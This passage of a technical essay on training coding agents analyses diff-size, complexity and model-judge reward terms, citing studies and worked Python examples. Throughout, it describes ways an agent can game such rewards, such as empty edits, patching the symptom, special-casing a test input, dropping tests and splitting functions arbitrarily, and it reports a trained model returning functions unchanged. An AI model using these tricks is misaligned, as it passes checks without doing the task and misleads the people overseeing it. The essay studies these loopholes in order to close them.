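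Models can avoid much of this excess when asked. When Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request, the average excess across 50 model settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. The instruction still leaves some excess for a reward to reduce. GPT-5.5, for example, had an excess of 0.157 with it. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which measures the share of a model's edits that the repair needed, no frontier model exceeded 72% even when told to debug minimally. For patches to whole repositories, Goel and colleagues cite *Refine After Generation* (2026) as finding that such prompts barely help. *Refine After Generation* trains a small model to shorten the patch afterwards.

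Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model wrote them. In the decided cases, the majority found the repair with the lower excess distance easier to review 94.8% of the time and more faithful to the original 96.9% of the time. In a separate audit of 100 working repairs with high excess distance, 82.3% of the 96 clear cases contained unnecessary edits. The rest were valid alternative fixes, so the measure also penalizes some repairs just for taking a different approach.

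### Training on the excess distance

Zhu and colleagues then put the measure into a reward:

reward = 0.1 − excess, if the repair passes its tests

reward = −0.2, if it fails or does not parse

The one-token repair of `heavy_parcels` earns 0.1, and the version with the guard earns 0.1 − 0.216 = −0.116. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 earns less than a broken one, and GPT-5.5's average excess is almost exactly 0.3. This setting would be dangerous for tasks that need a rewrite, but here the correct fix is always tiny.

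The excess can be negative, so a repair smaller than the reference fix earns more than 0.1. Such repairs occur, but in a function of average length, each token saved adds less than 0.01.

They trained Qwen3-4B on 4,141 broken programs, with 16 rollouts per program, and compared reinforcement learning with three other methods. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated the reference fixes. In the second, it imitated its own smallest working repairs. In the third, preference training, it learned to prefer its smallest working repair to its largest. They tested all four methods on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds.

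| Method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | Change on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Imitating own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The model that imitated reference fixes had learned to reverse particular kinds of damage. It did very well on those but failed on more than half of the new bugs. It also lost much of its general programming ability, measured by a separate benchmark in the last column. Reinforcement learning preserved that ability and produced the smallest repairs of the three methods that still worked on new bugs.

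The edit term seems to have helped correctness as well. With a reward for correctness alone, the pass rate on new bugs was 73.5% and the excess was 0.189. The trained model also made smaller edits when repairing real Java bugs, changing about 35 tokens per repair instead of 52. But it fixed only 7% of them, about as many as before training.

### PRepair

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder models to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and rewarded them only for correctness. As training went on, the models repaired more programs but also rewrote more of each one.

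Their remedy, edit-aware GRPO, measures lines instead of tokens:

edit cost = line edits ÷ number of lines in the broken program

penalty = sigmoid((edit cost − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation)

reward = 1 − β × penalty for a working repair, and 0 for a failing one

The mean and standard deviation cover only the working repairs in the group, and the sigmoid function maps the result to between 0 and 1. The penalty applies only if the share of working repairs in the group reaches a threshold. Below it, every working repair earns 1. The main Python result for the 7B model used a β of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.8, so at least seven of eight rollouts had to pass for the penalty to apply.

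With these settings, a working repair receives a reward of 0.963 if its edit cost is one standard deviation above the mean and 0.987 if it is one below. Every working repair receives at least 0.95, whereas the reward of Zhu and colleagues can rank a working repair below a failed one. The formula needs only the broken program and the group's own repairs, not a reference fix.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels β when all eight repairs work, so even with this small weight, the model learns as strongly from edit size as it would with a β of 0.5. The weight matters only in groups with a failure, where it sets the size of the edit penalty relative to the penalty for being wrong.

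| 7B model | Python: works | Python: works, no larger than reference | Verilog: works | Verilog: works, no larger than reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness reward only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Edit-aware GRPO | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Adding the edit penalty to the correctness reward raised the share of working Verilog repairs that were as small as the reference fix from about one in eight to nearly all. Correctness did not fall at this model size, but the 3B model scored about 1.5 points lower on Python than it did with the correctness-only reward.

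The threshold seems less important than its place in the design suggests. Without it, the 7B model still repaired 90.7% of the Python programs, with edits just as small. Raising β to 0.25 lowered the pass rate more, to 88.8%.

### CROCODIL and the empty edit

Both of these studies involved repairing planted bugs. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) used changes that developers had made to Rust projects, including changes that added new behaviour. One language model wrote a function from scratch, then the same model or a different one applied the developer's change to it. Four of the five models tended to change less when editing their own code. They did so in 14 of 16 comparisons, though only seven of the differences were statistically significant.

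To train against this, they scaled the size of the model's edit by the size of the developer's:

size = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1)

similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × model's size ÷ developer's size)

execution = 0.2 if the code builds + 0.4 × share of old tests passed + 0.4 × share of new tests passed

reward = similarity × execution

The old and new tests correspond to the pass-to-pass and fail-to-pass tests of a bug-fixing task. Because of the multiplication, an edit that doesn't build gets no reward, however small it is.

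A correct edit of the developer's size earns 1 ÷ 1.33, or about 0.75. Suppose instead that the developer changed 79 characters on four lines and the agent returns the function unchanged. The developer's size is 80 × 5 = 400 and the agent's is 1 × 1 = 1, so the similarity is 0.999. If the old function still builds and passes its old tests, the execution score is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.6, and the agent earns about 0.6 without changing anything.

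An agent that completes the task correctly can score below one that ignores it once its edit is about twice the size of the developer's. Size is the number of characters multiplied by the number of lines, so an edit needs only about 42% more of each to be twice as large.

In the evaluation, the empty edit would usually have earned a lower reward. Unchanged functions built in only 19% to 37% of cases, depending on which model had written them, probably because the rest of the developer's change had altered code they relied on. Even if every function that built also passed its old tests, the average reward would have been between 0.11 and 0.22. That still gives a weak model an incentive to submit an empty edit when it can't solve the task.

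Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B, which made the largest edits of the five models. On functions written by Qwen3.5, its average edit shrank from 413 characters to 233, while the share of tasks on which it passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. Much of the reduction in edit size came from tasks that the model failed before or after training. On tasks it passed both times, the average fell only from 93 characters to 74, and it did not fall at all when the functions were written by Olmo3.1 32B.

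The trained model returned 19.94% of the functions unchanged, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the similarity reward. It also often failed to carry a renamed identifier through a function. In one task that required replacing the error type `LexError` with `Reject`, the untrained model made the change but the trained model kept `LexError`.

This is the best evidence that a diff reward can produce changes that are too small, and it belongs in the strongest grade because it comes from a training experiment. The harm was modest, because the untrained model passed only 6% to 17% of the tests on the tasks where the trained model changed nothing. A trainer could remove the incentive to change nothing by giving no reward unless at least one new test passes. The planted-bug experiments did not have this problem, because an unchanged program fails its tests and is scored as a failure.

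### Testing each part of a patch

In November 2026, Goel and colleagues at Microsoft measured over-editing by splitting each patch into units, mostly blocks of adjacent changed lines, then undoing one unit at a time and rerunning the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the unit as unneeded. This method doesn't require deciding how large a patch should be.

In one example, `parse_date("")` should return `None` but raises an error. An agent's patch has four units: a type check, the fix, a renamed variable and a debug logging line. Undoing the fix makes a test fail, but undoing any of the other three does not, so only one of the four units is needed.

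They applied this to 7,660 successful patches by 18 models running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Of the edits that the task's tests did not require or could not grade, 61% were tests, 21% code and 13% documentation. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, 58% of such edits were code.

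On average, 88.7% of agents' code units on SWE-bench Verified were needed, slightly more than the 86.4% for developers. But this result depends on the tests, which don't cover everything a developer meant to fix. Goel and colleagues also tried a stricter standard that counts an untested unit as needed if it makes the program behave like the developer's version. Developers then scored 97.0% and agents 92.5%. That standard favours developers because it uses their own patch as the reference, so it is still unclear whether agents write more unneeded code than people.

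When Goel and colleagues tested the unneeded code with additional inputs, 89% of the units changed what the program did, for example by swallowing an exception. The agent wrote most of this code in its first version of the fix, and hardly any was left over from debugging. Removing it afterwards is risky, because an automatic method that undid every unit not needed to pass the available tests broke about one patch in nine. These findings are a reason to train the model to write less unneeded code.

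The share of needed units would be hard to use as a reward. Computing it requires a test run for each unit of each rollout. An agent could also game it by writing an unneeded check directly beside the fix, because both would fall into the same block and the whole block would count as needed.

### Patching the symptom

A small diff is easy to get by stopping the error where it appears instead of where it starts. Take a shop that reads orders from a file:

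```python
def read_order(row):
    return Order(weight=row.get("kg"))

def shipping_cost(order):
    return 5 + 2 * order.weight
```

American orders give the weight in pounds, under `lb`. Their `weight` is therefore `None`, and `shipping_cost` crashes. One changed line stops the crash:

```python
    return 5 + 2 * (order.weight or 0)
```

Every American customer is now charged as if the box were empty. The correct repair converts pounds to kilograms in `read_order`, which takes several lines. If the test only checks that the program no longer crashes, both repairs pass and the diff term gives the wrong one a higher reward.

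The evidence is middle-grade, meaning that the behaviour has been observed in existing agents. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) had agents repair crashes in an operating system's kernel. Some patches returned early to avoid the failing check, and others silently replaced a bad value with a valid one. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a model that removed a suspicious line or put a condition around it and missed the cause. Neither paper connects this behaviour to a reward for small diffs, but such a reward would reinforce it wherever the tests are weak and the real repair is longer.

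### Special cases and dense lines

An agent can also make an exception for the one input it knows about. If a bug report complains that a member's 10 kg express delivery should cost 28.8, this passes a test of that example:

```python
    if (weight, speed, member) == (10, "express", True):
        return 28.8
```

None of the three training studies reports special-casing, so the evidence for it as a way of gaming diff size gets the weakest grade. Their tasks gave the model little reason to try it, because when the real fix is one token, a special case is a larger edit and earns less reward. The reward would favor a special case when the real fix takes twenty lines and the special case is shorter. The remedy is to use hidden tests with other inputs.

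Packing logic into dense lines works only against some measures. Suppose a pricing function needs a member discount and a surcharge for fragile goods. The readable version inserts four lines before the final `return cost`:

```python
    if member:
        cost *= 0.9
    if fragile:
        cost += 4
    return cost
```

The dense version changes one line:

```python
    return cost * (0.9 if member else 1) + (4 if fragile else 0)
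```

The readable version counts as four line edits and the dense one as only one, even though the readable version adds fewer tokens (12 versus 16, ignoring line breaks). Ke and colleagues defend counting lines because reviewers read diffs line by line, and because replacing a single token can change the whole meaning of a statement. Both are fair points, but counting lines still favors the dense version. Reformatting the code before counting would separate statements that the agent had joined with semicolons, but it would not expand a conditional expression into an if statement.

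The only evidence that models game the score by squeezing changes into fewer lines is again the score's definition, and the limited data suggest otherwise. When Ke and colleagues measured their Verilog repairs in tokens instead, the edit-aware model still did far better than the others, with 67.7% of its repairs both working and no larger than the reference. A model that had only squeezed its changes into fewer lines would have done worse by that measure.

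### Omitted tests and duplicated code

Tests make up so much of what agents add that leaving them out is the easiest way to shrink a patch. Suppose a trainer applied CROCODIL's similarity score to whole patches, and characters grew in proportion to lines. A patch with 2.33 times as many lines and characters as the developer's would score 0.36. Removing its tests would shrink it to 1.09 times the developer's size and raise its score to 0.72.

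Skipping tests to keep a diff small would hurt the project. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code, and the tests that agents had added caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. No training run has shown that a diff reward makes agents write fewer tests, so this loophole, too, is inferred from how the reward is defined. It is easy to close by leaving test files out of the diff count.

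A diff term favours keeping duplicated code when removing it changes more lines than editing each copy. In the nested pricing function from the first section, a new price per kilogram takes four changed lines, while replacing the four copies of the formula with a lookup table means rewriting all thirteen lines of the body. The evidence for this effect is of the weakest grade, although in CROCODIL a trained model avoided a similar kind of scattered edit when it missed renames.

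Many reviewers would also prefer the small diff here. The Chromium project, which develops the code behind Google's browser, advises programmers to propose refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) separately from changes in behaviour. A reviewer can then check the refactoring quickly, because nothing should behave differently. So an agent that changes only the four prices has done the task properly. But a human programmer can propose the cleanup the next day, while an agent in training moves on to an unrelated task. If every task penalises changed lines and none asks for refactoring, the agent is never rewarded for removing a copy.

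### When the best change is large

Some tasks have no small solution. Google gives the example of changing the argument type of a public method, which may force edits in dozens of files. Such a change can still be focused if it does only one thing, and focus is a better goal than small size. An agent games the reward for small diffs when it keeps a change small by leaving out part of the task.

Scaling the diff term by the developer's edit, as CROCODIL does, adjusts for the size of the task but assumes that the developer's solution was a good one. GRPO partly adjusts for task size without a reference, because a penalty that every working rollout incurs, such as for touching forty files, hardly changes their relative scores. But a rollout that updates only thirty of the forty files, and passes because no test covers the other ten, gets the best score in the group. A compiler or type checker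 would catch many such omissions, so a diff term is safer when the trainer also requires the whole project to build and pass its type checks.

Testing each unit works well for a change like this, since undoing any one of the edits should break the build or a test. It works badly for refactoring, because if an agent moves a repeated formula into a helper function and replaces four copies with calls to it, the program still works after any one replacement is undone, so the method counts all four as unneeded.

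For this reason, it makes sense to choose the tasks before the formula. Zhu and colleagues limit their measure to local repairs and exclude refactoring and new features, where a broad rewrite may be intentional. A trainer can do the same by applying the diff term to bug fixes and setting its weight to zero when a task asks for restructuring. For a mixed task, such as a bug fix that is only safe after some cleanup, someone still has to judge whether the extra edits belong in the change.

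## Limits on complexity and function size

A complexity term penalizes functions that branch too much or are too long, because programmers expect such functions to be hard to understand and test. Unlike a diff term, it scores the code that results from an agent's change rather than the change itself.

### Two ways to count complexity

Cyclomatic complexity comes from McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*. McCabe drew a function as a graph, with a node for each block of code and an edge for each possible step from one block to the next. For e edges and n nodes, the complexity is

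v = e − n + 2

Cyclomatic complexity, v, is the number of linearly independent paths through a function, meaning that every route through the function is some combination of them. It also equals the number of decisions plus one, so you can calculate it without drawing the control-flow graph. Each `if` or loop is a decision. In practice, each `and` or `or` in a condition counts as another, since `if a and b` does the same as one `if` inside another.

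Cognitive complexity is a later measure from Sonar, the company behind SonarQube. *Cognitive Complexity* (Campbell, 2023) defines the scoring rules. Each loop, conditional or exception handler adds 1, plus 1 for every level of nesting around it. An `else` adds 1 at any depth. A run of the same logical operator adds 1 regardless of length, and a switch statement adds 1 including all its cases. Early returns and the function itself add nothing.

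The comments in this function show both counts:

```python

# cyclomatic  cognitive
def count_late(orders, today):              #     1           0
    late = 0
    for order in orders:                    #    +1          +1
        if order.due < today:               #    +1          +2
            if not order.paid or order.held:  #  +2          +4
                late += 1
    return late                             #    =5          =7
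```

The last condition adds 2 to the cyclomatic score, 1 for the `if` and 1 for the `or`. It adds 4 to the cognitive score, 3 for the `if` because it is nested inside two other structures and 1 for the `or`. The nested pricing function from the first section has a cyclomatic complexity of 5 and a cognitive complexity of 12, while the short version scores 2 and 1.

### How well the scores predict difficulty

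McCabe's own evidence was informal. Members of one project gave him 24 subroutines from a graphics system, some with complexity scores above 50. He then learned that the members had picked these subroutines because they were troublesome, and that ranking them by complexity gave nearly the same order as ranking them by reliability.

*A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* (Shepperd, 1988) reviewed later studies and found erratic results. One study of 165 procedures from the Unix operating system found a strong correlation between complexity and errors, but it seems to have left out every procedure without errors. In another, errors per thousand lines fell as complexity rose. The clearest result was that complexity rises with length, and in several studies a plain line count predicted problems better than complexity did.

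McCabe proposed complexity limits as a replacement for length limits. He pointed out that a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive `if` statements could have 33.5 million distinct paths. A short function can therefore be hard to test, but studies suggest that in much ordinary code the two limits flag the same functions.

Cognitive complexity has better support as a measure of readability. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (2020) pooled about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets from earlier experiments. People took longer to understand snippets with higher scores and rated them as harder. The paper concludes that the metric reflects at least some aspects of understandability. In the over-editing study by Zhu, Lim and Kan, added cognitive complexity also agreed moderately with the reviewers' judgments.

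All of this evidence is correlational, and none of the code came from a model trained to get a low score. Functions with a score of 4 may usually be easy to read because their authors kept them simple, so pushing a function's score down to 4 may not make it easy to read.

### Limits, averages and totals

McCabe recommended a cyclomatic complexity limit of 10 per function, which he called reasonable "but not magical". Programmers had to split or rewrite any function that exceeded it. He allowed an exception for long case statements, where the limit seemed unreasonable.

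The simplest reward based on this rule subtracts a fixed amount for each function with complexity above 10. It gives no credit for reducing a function's complexity from 40 to 12, or from 10 to 3. It also penalizes some tasks more than others. In the data from Huang and colleagues, o3's correct programs had an average complexity of 5.9 on easy problems and 13.5 on hard ones. GRPO reduces this problem by comparing rollouts on the same task.

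A trainer could instead penalize the average cyclomatic complexity per function or the repository total, but splitting a function affects them differently. Each function's complexity starts at 1, so every new helper raises the total by 1 but usually lowers the average. An agent could lower the average further by adding one-line functions that nothing calls.

Splitting a function lowers total complexity only if it removes repeated decisions. By Shepperd's formula, a helper with complexity v that the program calls u times subtracts (v − 1) × (u − 1) from the total and adds 1. Suppose an agent moves the repeated price formula in the nested pricing function into a helper. The price formula contains no decisions, so v is 1 and nothing is subtracted. The total rises by 1, although the next price change now takes one edit instead of four.

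Cognitive complexity does not add a point for each new function. If an agent moves a nested block into a helper, the nesting count restarts at zero and the total goes down. Campbell designed the metric this way because a well-named function call lets the reader skip the details. She wrote in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, which introduced the metric, that people would try to improve whatever Sonar measured, so the rules should encourage good habits. But the total goes down by the same amount when the helper has a meaningless name.

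### Splitting a function to get under the limit

This function prices an order. It has 11 decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 12 and it breaks McCabe's limit:

```python
def quote(order, customer, today):
    goods = weight = fee = 0
    for item in order.items:                            # 1
        price = item.price
        if item.on_sale:                                # 2
            price *= 0.8
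        if item.count >= 10:                            # 3
            price *= 0.95
        goods += price * item.count
        weight += item.weight * item.count
    if weight > 30:                                     # 4
        fee += 15
    if order.express:                                   # 5
        fee += 12
    if order.abroad:                                    # 6
        fee += 20
    if customer.member:                                 # 7
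        goods *= 0.9
    if customer.is_new:                                 # 8
        goods -= 5
    if order.coupon and order.coupon.expires >= today:  # 9, 10
        goods -= order.coupon.value
    if goods > 200:                                     # 11
        fee = 0
    return goods + fee
```

An agent can get under the limit by cutting after decisions 4 and 8 and handing every variable to every piece:

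```python
def quote(order, customer, today):
    goods = weight = fee = 0
    goods, weight, fee = part_1(order, customer, today, goods, weight, fee)
    goods, weight, fee = part_2(order, customer, today, goods, weight, fee)
    goods, weight, fee = part_3(order, customer, today, goods, weight, fee)
    return goods + fee

def part_2(order, customer, today, goods, weight, fee):
    if order.express:
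        fee += 12
    if order.abroad:
        fee += 20
    if customer.member:
        goods *= 0.9
    if customer.is_new:
        goods -= 5
    return goods, weight, fee
```

`part_1` and `part_3` hold the other lines unchanged. The three helpers have 4, 4 and 3 decisions and score 5, 5 and 4, and the caller scores 1. The maximum has fallen from 12 to 5, but the total has risen from 12 to 15. The code is also harder to work with, because a programmer who wants to change the shipping fees has to read all three parts. The surcharge for heavy parcels is in the first, the express fee is in the second, and the rule for free shipping is in the third.

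A better split gives each helper one job:

```python
def quote(order, customer, today):
    goods, weight = item_totals(order.items)
    goods = apply_discounts(goods, order.coupon, customer, today)
    return goods + shipping_fee(order, weight, goods)

def shipping_fee(order, weight, goods):
    if goods > 200:
        return 0
    fee = 0
    if weight > 30:
        fee += 15
    if order.express:
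        fee += 12
    if order.abroad:
        fee += 20
    return fee
```

`item_totals` contains the loop, and `apply_discounts` contains the rules for members, new customers and coupons. The shipping rules are now in one place, and a programmer can test them without creating a customer. The caller reads as a summary of how the shop prices an order.

| Measure | Original | Cut by position | Cut by job |
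|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cyclomatic complexity | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Average cyclomatic complexity | 12 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Highest cognitive complexity | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Total cognitive complexity | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Helpers called from one place | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Most parameters in one function | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Values passed into and out of helpers | 0 | 27 | 12 |

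Cyclomatic complexity doesn't distinguish the two splits, and cognitive complexity barely does. A limit of 20 lines per function would also reject the original and accept both splits. Counting single-use helpers doesn't distinguish them either, because each split has three. Nor does the simplest measure of coupling, the number of other functions a function depends on, because both callers depend on three.

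The amount of data the pieces exchange helps distinguish a good split from a bad one. By default, Pylint reports functions with more than five parameters, so it would report all three parts of the bad split and none of the good one. But an agent could put the six variables into a dictionary and write `part_2(state)`. This would pass the check, and the parameter list would no longer show which variables the helper uses.

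Splitting functions well is worth encouraging. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026) tracked the eyes of beginners as they read small programs, some with a piece of logic in its own method and others with the same logic written inline. On the more complex tasks, readers of the version with a separate method jumped back to earlier code less often and found that version easier. The exercises were tiny, such as computing a factorial, so the result is weak evidence about large codebases.

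### What agents do when they see the score

Asking a model for better code does little to reduce complexity. Kadam found that complexity barely changed after a single prompt asking for quality. In *Improving Code Comprehension through Cognitive-Load Aware Automated Refactoring for Novice Programmers* (2026), GPT-5's refactoring of programming exercises lowered cognitive complexity in 35% of cases and raised it in 29%.

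Giving the agent a measurement has a much larger effect. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-30B refactor each of 24,620 solutions to programming-contest problems twice. It relied on its own judgment in one run and could query CodeHealth in the other. CodeHealth is a score from 1 to 10 that combines findings such as long methods, deep nesting and too many arguments.

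In Java, moving code into a new method made up 45% of the agent's refactoring operations with the score and 6% without it. With the score, the number of overlong methods fell by 96%, but the number of methods with too many arguments rose from 1,080 to 4,825. That number also rose without the score, but by less than half as much. With the score, 68.6% of Java programs still passed their tests, compared with 77.2% without it.

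CodeHealth penalizes excess arguments, yet the score improved in 82% of the guided Java runs. Adding a parameter check to a complexity reward may therefore not be enough, because an agent can still raise its total reward when the penalty is smaller than the gain.

In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) looked more closely at how the scores fell. After each turn in which an agent changed code, they gave it a list of the changed functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6. A control group got the same general advice about clean code but no measurements. They compared the structure of the resulting code using the share of a program's complexity in functions scoring above 10, a measure adapted from SlopCodeBench.

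On SlopCodeBench, this share was between 43% and 70% in the control runs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. With the measurements, it fell below 1%, with no detectable effect on correctness. Chapados and colleagues then repeated the calculation, counting every function called from only one place as part of its caller. For these three models, 86% to 91% of the improvement disappeared. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept most of its improvement, but its share had started under 5%.

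This does not mean that 90% of the splits were bad, because putting the helpers back undoes good splits along with bad ones. Both versions of `quote` would return to a score of 12. Chapados and colleagues therefore treat the calculation as a sensitivity check. They also read the 20 largest reductions from the DeepSeek and GLM runs and judged that 17 had divided the code into named, testable concepts. The total number of branches fell by 14% to 16% for the three models, which splitting alone can't explain.

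The agents also had instructions not to scatter related logic across meaningless helpers, which a bare complexity reward does not include. In one session that Hagatulah and colleagues read, the agent gave up on a finding after three attempts and concluded that the structure was inherent to the algorithm. A complexity reward would have given a higher score to a rollout that cleared the finding by splitting the code at an arbitrary point.

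Both studies used prompted agents, so they provide moderate evidence that agents pursuing a complexity score split functions heavily, sometimes with poor results. Evidence from training is weaker. The reward used by Robeyns and Aitchison included complexity limits and Pylint's argument check, but they report only a combined quality score, which doesn't show whether their models learned to split functions. The claim that training would teach models to split functions mechanically is a prediction based on the metric's definition and the behaviour of prompted agents.

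### Other ways to lower the score

Leaving out a branch lowers a function's complexity score. In *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the model that passed the most tests reduced the average maximum complexity from 4.60 to 3.29. Llama 3.2 reached 2.87, but many of its programs were incomplete or wrong. A reward for passing tests penalizes the omission if the tests cover the missing branch.

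For the remaining tricks, the only evidence is the counting rules. A lookup table is one of them, even though it was also what made the short pricing function in the first section better. In `quote`, an agent could replace decisions 5 and 6 with this:

```python
FEES = {(False, False): 0, (False, True): 20,
        (True, False): 12, (True, True): 32}

fee += FEES[order.express, order.abroad]
```

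Both complexity scores go down by 2. But the express fee now affects two entries, and a third yes-or-no rule would double the table to eight entries. Shepperd cites a similar objection, that a decision table scores much lower than the equivalent `if` statements but has just as many boundary cases to test. A table makes code simpler when each entry is an independent fact, such as the base price for one delivery speed, but not when the entries are precomputed combinations of several rules.

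Merging conditions can also help or harm. Three nested `if` statements have a cognitive complexity of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, while one `if` with two `and`s scores 2 and is usually easier to read. An agent can go further and hide the operators in a function call:

```python
if all([order.coupon, order.coupon.expires >= today]):
```

The version with `all` counts as one decision instead of two, but it crashes on every order without a coupon because Python evaluates the whole list before it calls `all`. The original `and` stopped evaluating when the coupon was missing.

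Comprehensions, Python's compact notation for loops, can reduce the cognitive score even more. Campbell's specification charges for loops and conditionals but does not list comprehensions. Read literally, it gives this version of `count_late` a score of 2 instead of 7, for the `and` and the `or`:

```python
def count_late(orders, today):
    return sum(1 for o in orders
               if o.due < today and (not o.paid or o.held))
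```

Many Python programmers would prefer this version. But under the same reading, a comprehension with three loops and a condition on each also adds nothing to the score, apart from any logical operators. Whether cyclomatic complexity includes these loops and conditions depends on the tool. Radon, a common one for Python, counts them, so a trainer can close this loophole by choosing the right tool.

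An agent can also move logic into code that the tool doesn't measure. If the reward covers only the files or classes that existed before the change, complexity in new ones isn't penalized. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that when coding agents extracted a subclass, the original class shrank by a median of 87.5 lines and the summed complexity of its methods fell by 11.5. The new class takes over part of that complexity, so a reward that scored only the original class would count the move as a simplification. Scoring every source file before and after the change fixes this for code in the same language, but a Python complexity tool would still miss rules moved into a database query or a configuration file.

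## Design ratings from a model judge

A model judge can recognize that `part_2` is a bad name for a function that mixes shipping fees with customer discounts, which none of the measures in the last section can detect. Some developers therefore add a judge's rating to the reward. A judge can also catch problems missed by terms that need less compute. In Kadam's tests, feeding analyzer findings back to the models improved the analyzer's counts, but a judge rated the code from every model lower.

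The drawback is that the rating depends on text that the agent wrote, and the agent can put anything it likes into that text.

### What a judge reads and returns

A judge usually gets the task description, the agent's diff and a rubric. The trainer may add other files from the repository, screenshots of the running program or the agent's explanation of its change.

A model judge can give a numeric score, answer yes or no to each criterion in the rubric, or pick the better of two programs. Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024), in *CodeUltraFeedback*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for a score from 1 to 5, which a trainer could rescale and use as the quality score q. If the judge compares pairs of rollouts, each rollout's score can be the share of its comparisons that it wins. A group of four rollouts contains six pairs.

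Suppose the shop from the first section wants an overnight service with a base price of 25. The short pricing function keeps its base prices in a table called `BASE`, so the best change is one new table entry. The agent submits this instead:

```diff
 def shipping_cost(weight, speed, member):
+    if speed == "overnight":
+        cost = 25 + 2 * weight
+        if member:
+            cost = cost * 0.9
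+        return cost
     cost = BASE[speed] + 2 * weight
```

A judge could grade it against this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight delivery costs 25 plus 2 per kilogram | 3 | yes |
| The other speeds cost the same as before | 3 | yes |
| The new base price is in the `BASE` table | 2 | no |
| The price formula appears only once | 2 | no |
| The diff contains no unrelated changes | 1 | yes |

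The score is the weight of the criteria the diff meets divided by the total weight. This diff scores 7 ÷ 11, or 0.64, and the one-line solution scores 1. The score has a weight of 0.2 in the reward, so the two working solutions earn 1.13 and 1.20, respectively.

The first two criteria repeat what the tests already check. Without them, the agent's diff would score 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 instead of 0.64, while the one-line solution would still score 1. Correctness criteria therefore dilute the design rating when the reward already includes tests. The third and fourth criteria penalize the same mistake twice, and a good solution that moved all the prices to a configuration file would fail the third.

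### SWE-1.5 and Agentic Rubrics

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, used rubrics to train SWE-1.5. According to Teo and colleagues, senior engineers and open-source maintainers helped design the training tasks. Tests grade correctness, rubrics grade code quality and approach, and an agent operates the finished product in a browser to check whether its features work. Many tasks combine all three. Before training, human experts tried to trick the graders. The announcement reports a near-frontier score on SWE-Bench Pro, which measures correctness, but no measurement of code quality. The training run was relatively small, and Teo and colleagues expect stronger effects on quality in later models.

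To write the third criterion in the example, someone had to know that the repository has a `BASE` table. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent find out such things first. Their agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, explored the repository for up to 30 turns and then wrote a rubric with weights from 1 to 3. The criteria covered four areas:

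- file changes, which should be small and local
- the requirements in the task description
- integrity, such as not weakening tests or starting broad refactorings
- expected behaviour when the program runs

GPT-5 then answered yes or no to each criterion, and the answers were weighted into a score as in the example. The model was given the task, the rubric and the final patch, but did not run any code.

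Raghavendra and colleagues used the scores to choose among finished patches. They had a model write 16 patches for each problem in SWE-bench Verified, then checked whether the top-rated patch passed the hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
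| Rubric written by an agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

These figures measure correctness, not design. The closest evidence on design comes from patches that passed the tests but had a rubric score below 0.7. In a sample of 100 problems, 54% of the failed criteria for these patches pointed to something useful, most often a missed root cause or edge case. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the task. GPT-5 both graded the patches and classified the failed criteria, so the classification is not an independent check on the grading.

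Even the developers' own patches sometimes lost points for file changes, because the rubric prescribed where the edit should go. Used as a reward, this criterion would have the same problem as a diff term, and it would train the agent to make the change the rubric's author had in mind.

### The Themis reward models

Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, trained a different kind of judge, called a reward model. It reads a task and a program and outputs a single number, r, without writing a verdict. They trained it on more than 350,000 pairs of programs in which one was known to be better, using this formula:

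probability that A is better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If program A's number, r, is 1 higher than the other program's, the model gives A a 73% chance of being the better program. If it is 3 higher, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the model so that the better program in each pair gets the higher number. Only the differences between numbers affect these probabilities, so the scale is arbitrary, although Paul and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the numbers close to zero. A trainer who adds r to a test reward should rescale it first, or the arbitrary scale will partly determine how much design counts toward the combined reward.

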